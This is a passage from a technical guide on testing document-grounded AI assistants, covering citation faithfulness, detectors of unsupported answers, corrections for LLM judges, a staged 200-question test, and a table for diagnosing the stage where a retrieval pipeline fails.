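Claude Opus 5 copied accurately but quoted too little. "On 30 days' written notice" is a genuine quotation, but it doesn't show which contract it belongs to. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so those sections contained most of the missing support. The three lighter models often failed to copy the text or to cite anything at all. A model that fits on a phone will probably fail in the same ways.

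The program can copy the quotations instead. It numbers the sentences in each passage, the model gives a number, and the program prints that sentence. Langlais and colleagues believe that Anthropic's citation feature works in a similar way. They preferred to train their models to write the quotations, partly because inserted quotations could be as long as a paragraph. For an ordinary small model, inserted sentences are safer because the model can't misquote them, though it can still choose the wrong one.

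### When the citation doesn't support the sentence

Even large commercial systems often cite a source that doesn't support the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined models that search the web and found that 30.6% of their citations did not match the source's content. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across models.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) separates good answers with incomplete citations from answers that are themselves flawed. If the assistant correctly answers "30 days' notice, by post to the registered office" but cites only clause 14, the user also needs a citation to clause 19. If it invents an email address, the answer itself is wrong, and adding a citation won't fix it.

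A citation can point to the right passage even when the model answered from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested for this in *Cited but Unused*, using a method similar to that of Longpre and colleagues. They changed a number or date everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. If the model repeated the old value, it had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and highest for the 14-billion-parameter one. The four largest models in the study attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to other claims.

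The problem should be rarer with private documents. For Qwen2.5-7B, 13.2% of claims came from memory when the model could produce the value without passages, compared with 2.9% when it couldn't.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect these claims with entailment models, the kind Setiawan used to check for contradictions, but the results were no better than chance. They attribute this to the language model's tendency to pick a citation that agrees with its answer, but that doesn't fit their own test. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory agreed with the altered passage on the value in question, and the entailment model failed to detect the difference.

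A plain text search for the number would have caught all 35, and would have wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the cited claims that did come from the passages. It was certain to catch all 35 because the edits removed the old value, but users still need to know when a number in an answer doesn't match its source. The program should check that every number and date in a sentence appears in the passage it cites, allowing for variants such as "thirty" and "30". This won't catch a number taken from the wrong clause, such as the 14 days for reporting damage.

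### Testing each sentence for support

An entailment model can catch some of those errors. The program splits the answer into sentences and compares each one with each passage. If E(p, s) is the estimated probability that passage p supports sentence s, the answer's score is

score = min over sentences ( max over passages E(p, s) )

Each sentence gets its highest score against any passage, and the whole answer gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence. Suppose "You must give 30 days' notice" scores 0.95 against clause 14 and 0.10 against the price list, while "Send it to the sales team" scores 0.05 and 0.20. The answer scores 0.20, and the program can highlight the second sentence. A correct sentence may score low if it combines facts from two passages.

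In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran an entailment model with 184 million parameters on a laptop CPU. It made 3.9 checks a second, so checking three sentences against three passages each would take a little over two seconds. On short answers to questions, 86.5% of the answers it flagged were unsupported (precision), and it flagged 62.5% of all unsupported answers (recall).

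Long sources need to be split into pieces for checking. When the model received only the first 800 characters of a long document, it did little better than chance at checking summaries, with an AUC of 0.567. Comparing each summary sentence with each piece of the document raised the AUC to 0.683 but took about twenty times as many checks.

Faujdar and Kadvani got a better result on questions by adding a similarity score, but an office shouldn't copy this. ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers in their test set, HaluEval, and they resembled the source more than the right answers did. The combined detector therefore treated similarity as a sign of error, so it would penalise an assistant for quoting clause 14.

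### Detectors that fit on a laptop

Other small models learn from real answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. One family, which Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, introduced, labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, compared several detectors on the same 2,700 answers from a collection called RAGTruth. F1 here combines precision and recall, and the memory figures count two bytes per parameter:

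| Detector | Parameters | Memory | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-base | 150 million | 0.3 GB | 0.840 | 0.751 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 396 million | 0.8 GB | 0.864 | 0.792 |
| MiniCheck, an entailment model | 770 million | 1.5 GB | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for a verdict | 3 billion | 6 GB | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, with a classifier on its internal numbers | 3 billion | 6 GB | 0.879 | 0.738 |
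| The same classifier plus LettuceDetect-large | 3.4 billion | 7 GB | 0.915 | 0.809 |

Asking a small model whether an answer is supported is a poor check. Qwen almost never labelled an answer unsupported, although a simple classifier could detect unsupported answers from the model's internal numbers. But that classifier needs the model to run at 16-bit precision. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used a different precision from the one in training, the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. LettuceDetect is more practical on a laptop that also has to hold the generator.

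LettuceDetect and the classifier have an advantage in the table because they were trained on other answers in RAGTruth, unlike MiniCheck and the prompted Qwen. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports lower scores in general. Every detector it tested scored above 0.8 on HaluEval but below 0.7 on errors that models made naturally, and scores fell further when the source was longer than 5,000 characters. However, *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) found many unmarked errors in RAGTruth, so detectors were right to flag some of the text counted there as false alarms.

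Highlighting the exact unsupported words is harder still. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026), LettuceDetect's highlights on answers to questions had a precision of 66.9% and a recall of 62.1%. Newer versions of LettuceDetect include a 2-billion-parameter model from *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026). IBM offers an adapter for builders who already run Granite, which scores each sentence for support. Danilevsky and colleagues report its precision as 67.6% and its recall as 77.4% on whole answers to RAGTruth's questions.

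Some detectors instead ask the same model several times and compare its answers. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two 3-billion-parameter models at 4-bit precision, and the ranking nearly reversed from one model to the other. The models had no passages to draw on and got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right, so the result is weak evidence about which detector is best. It is still a good reason to test a detector with the model whose answers it will check.

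### What false alarms cost

False alarms matter more when errors are rare. About 35% of the answers in RAGTruth's test set were unsupported. For two generators whose rate of unsupported answers was near 10%, the classifier that Rathmayr and colleagues tested fell to an F1 of about 0.40.

An office's rate of unfaithful answers may be lower still. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are unfaithful, which is close to Gemma 4's rate with gold passages. Half the answers in Faujdar and Kadvani's test were unsupported, so the precision and recall they report imply that the entailment model flagged about 10% of the sound ones. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would catch 19 of the 30 unfaithful answers and flag 95 of the 970 sound ones.

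Abbas and colleagues give a rule for deciding whether flags are worth having. If missing an error costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging pays only when

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

Here the precision is 19/114, or 17%, so flagging is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible if a flag only displays the doubtful sentence beside its passage, which takes the user a few seconds to check, but much less plausible if the program withholds the answer.

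### A perfect check still passes a false source

Because a faithful answer can still be false, even a faithfulness checker that never made a mistake would give these results for four answers about the notice period:

| Answer | Passage in the prompt | Real notice period | Result of the check | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Clause 14, with 30 days | 30 days | Pass | Yes |
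| 80 days | Clause 14, misread as 80 days | 30 days | Pass | No |
| 30 days | The expired clause, with 30 days | 60 days | Pass | No |
| 60 days | The expired clause, with 30 days | 60 days | Fail | Yes |

The checker passes two wrong answers and rejects a right one. If 5% of the passages behind a set of faithful answers are false, 5% of the answers that pass will normally be wrong.

### How MAM-AI's judges went wrong

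Large models also make mistakes as judges. Ren used an open model with 120 billion parameters to score the general quality of MAM-AI's answers, after comparing the model's marks with physicians' marks on 6,853 examples. The model agreed with the physicians' consensus 81.6% of the time. Because most criteria were met, a judge that always marked a criterion as met would have agreed 85.2% of the time. Ren therefore measured agreement separately for the criteria that physicians had marked as met, where it was 84.0%, and for the others, where it was 67.9%.

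The same model failed Ren's tests as a judge of faithfulness because it counted refusals and omissions as invented content. Ren replaced it with Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter detector built for this task, but Lynx had the same fault to a lesser degree. Ren estimated that only 36% to 57% of its flags were correct. Ren therefore used GPT-5 to sort the flags into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions, refusals and unclear cases, and counted only the first two as unfaithful.

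This second step changed the outcome of a comparison. The figures below are for Gemma 4's answers to 2,989 questions with gold passages, leaving out a few unclear cases:

| Prompt | Contradictions and additions | Omissions and refusals | Rate from all these flags | Rate after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79 | 90 | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Final | 99 | 33 | 4.4% | 3.3% |

Without the sorting, the final prompt would seem to make the model more faithful instead of less.

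Lynx also missed some errors. To estimate how many, Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 answers that Lynx had passed for each combination of model and prompt, then applied the share it rejected to all the passed answers. Qwen3.5-397B with the longest prompt had the lowest rate of confirmed errors, 0.97%, but the highest estimated error rate, 96.0%. GPT-5 must have rejected about 48 of its 50 answers.

Qwen's answers were the longest, and GPT-5 counted sound medical advice as an unsupported addition if it wasn't in the three passages. An answer with many claims is also more likely to contain an unsupported one. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, about 10% of answers with five claims contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 45% of answers with thirty. Measuring the share of claims that are unsupported, instead of the share of answers that contain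 one, removes this effect.

Ren rejects the higher estimates, and 96.0% is clearly not a useful measure of how faithful Qwen is. But the additions were missing from the passages, so 0.97% is probably too low. The estimate also doesn't support the ranking of the two Gemma models as consistently as Ren suggests. Gemma 3n's estimated rate was higher than Gemma 4's for two prompts but lower for the longest one (47.2% against 53.9%).

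### Correcting a judge's score

If a builder knows how often a judge errs, simple arithmetic can correct the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of answers that the judge accepts, q₁ is the share of right answers that it accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 66% of an assistant's answers, the estimate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.60, so about 60% are right.

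A person has to mark a sample of answers to find q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues needed about 200 marked examples in one case to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points for a judge of this quality. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the corrected figure can become unstable with much smaller samples. Having a person mark every answer is therefore simpler for a test of 200 questions, while a judge becomes worthwhile for a test of thousands.

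### A test with five runs

The builder can extend the 60 audit questions to about 200, again from real users, and include some that the documents can't answer. For each question, a person writes down the right answer and the passages that contain it, or notes that there are none. A language model can suggest passages, but its choices vary between runs. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) asked a model ten times and kept only the passages it chose more than eight times.

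Each question then goes through up to five runs:

| Run | Passages in the prompt | Good result | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The model declines private questions | It will also guess when the search fails |
| 2 | Those that the search returns | A right answer if they contain it, otherwise an abstention | Any stage could be at fault |
| 3 | Gold passages | A right answer | The generator reads badly or refuses too often |
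| 4 | Gold passages with one value changed | The changed value | The model used its memory, or an unedited copy remains in the prompt |
| 5 | The outdated version | An abstention, or a statement that the document has expired | The model ignores the dates, so the filter has to keep old versions out |

Run 4 tests whether the model follows the document, so a model that passes will also repeat an error in a real one. The edit must include headings. Abbas and colleagues at first left the titles unchanged, and when they changed those too, roughly half the answers that had seemed to come from memory disappeared. The change should also be plausible, because Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the new date was 2 to 5 years away, but in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away.

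If 20 of the 200 questions have no answer in the documents, there are at most 940 answers to generate (two runs for all 200 questions and three more for the 180 that can be answered). At 43 seconds each, the speed of MAM-AI on a tablet's main processor, this would take about 11 hours. If time is short, runs 2 and 3 are the most important to mark by hand.

For each answer, the marker separately records whether it is right, wrong or an abstention, whether the passages in the prompt support each claim, and whether the citations point to the supporting passages. A single score would not distinguish a right answer based on the contract from a lucky guess.

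The program should also save the search query, the ranked passages and the complete prompt, because a right answer can hide a fault. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) examined 1,500 runs of five systems. At least one stage was faulty in 37% of the runs, and more than a third of those still ended in a right answer. In one of their examples, the search misses the section that explains what GDPR stands for, and the generator answers from memory. The same search fault would do more damage on a question about the company's own rules, which the generator probably could not answer from memory.

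Of the 357 wrong answers in the study, 71% had a fault before the generator. But an earlier fault can look like a generator fault, or the reverse. In another of Naveed and colleagues' examples, the generator received the passage with the number of days of parental leave, but the chatbot replied that the documents don't give the number, which looks like a search failure.

### A worked example with 200 questions

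Suppose that in run 2 the documents lack the answer to 20 questions, and the search misses the evidence for another 36. The search finds the evidence for the remaining 144, and the generator answers 115 of those correctly. The generator also answers 22 of the 56 questions for which it has no evidence.

Each question counts against the first stage that failed, much as in *RAGExplorer* (2026), which puts each wrong answer through an ordered series of checks. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved each rate. The Wilson interval, which also works for small samples, is

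(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96.

| Stage | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection contains the answer | 180 of 200 | 90.0% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| The search finds it, if it is there | 144 of 180 | 80.0% | 73.6% to 85.2% |
| The generator answers correctly, if it has the evidence | 115 of 144 | 79.9% | 72.6% to 85.6% |
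| The generator answers anyway, if it has no evidence | 22 of 56 | 39.3% | 27.6% to 52.4% |

The first three rates multiply to give the share of all questions with a right and supported answer: 0.900 × 0.800 × 0.799 = 57.5%, or 115 of 200. The search and the generator have almost the same rate, so the rates alone don't show which to repair first. It helps to estimate what each repair would achieve if it worked perfectly and the other stages stayed the same:

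| Repair | Extra right answers | Fewer answers without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Add documents for the 20 missing answers | 13 | 6 |
| Find the evidence for the other 36 questions | 29 | 14 |
| Answer all 144 questions with evidence correctly | 29 | 0 |
| Decline all 56 questions without evidence | 0 | 22 |

The builder should repair the search first. This would add as many right answers as a perfect generator would, and would also prevent 14 answers without evidence. It usually takes less work, too. The builder can look up where the missing passages ranked in those 36 searches. If many were just below the cut-off, including a few more passages may be enough. If they ranked far down, better splitting or keyword search is more likely to help.

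The order of repairs changes if a wrong answer could injure someone. A clinic should first reduce the 22 answers given without evidence, even though this adds no right answers and may cause some needless refusals. A stricter prompt takes little work, so an office can try one while it repairs the search, but it should test the two changes separately.

The whole test needs repeating after any repair. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), adding more passages kept improving the hit rate, but answer quality peaked and then declined. The best way to compare results before and after a repair is to count only the questions whose result changed. If 12 answers became right and 3 became wrong, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 3.5% if the repair made no difference. A split of 8 to 7 would be no evidence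 of an improvement.

### From symptom to stage

*RECTIFY* (2026) sorts failures into abstention, retrieval, grounding and generation problems, then suggests a more specific repair, because different retrieval failures need different remedies. The table below does something similar for a local assistant. Each test changes or inspects one thing, so its result points to one stage.

| Symptom | Likely stage | Test to confirm it |
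|---|---|---|
| A document never appears in the results, however the user words the question | Text extraction or indexing | Search for an exact sentence from the document, then open its extracted text |
| The right passage ranks just below the cut-off | Ranking | Include more passages, or run the keyword and embedding searches separately |
| Unrelated passages suddenly get high scores after an update | Embeddings | Check which model embedded the stored passages, then re-index a small test folder |
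| Two wordings of the same question get very different answers | Search | Compare the retrieved passages, then run both wordings with the same ones |
| The answer gives a rule without its exception | Splitting | Supply the whole section and ask again |
| The assistant stops citing sources or following instructions in a long chat | Context window | Count the tokens, then repeat the question in a new chat |
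| The assistant finds no answer, although the passage is in the prompt | Generator | Run the question with only the gold passage |
| The answer contains a detail that is in none of the passages | Search or collection, followed by a failure to abstain | Run it with the gold passage, then with no passages |
| The answer is vague | Collection, search or generator | Check the passages for the missing detail, then supply one that contains it |
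| The answer is right but the citation is wrong | Citation | Search all the passages in the prompt for the supporting sentence |
| The answer is right but no passage supports it | Search, hidden by the model's memory | Look for the gold passage in the saved results |
| The answer matches the extracted text but not the original page | Text extraction | Compare the extracted text with the page image |
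| The answer matches a genuine document that no longer applies | Version records or date filter | Check the dates in the passage's record, then search for a newer version |
| The answer matches the document, but the document is wrong | Source | Compare it with an independent record, or ask the person responsible |
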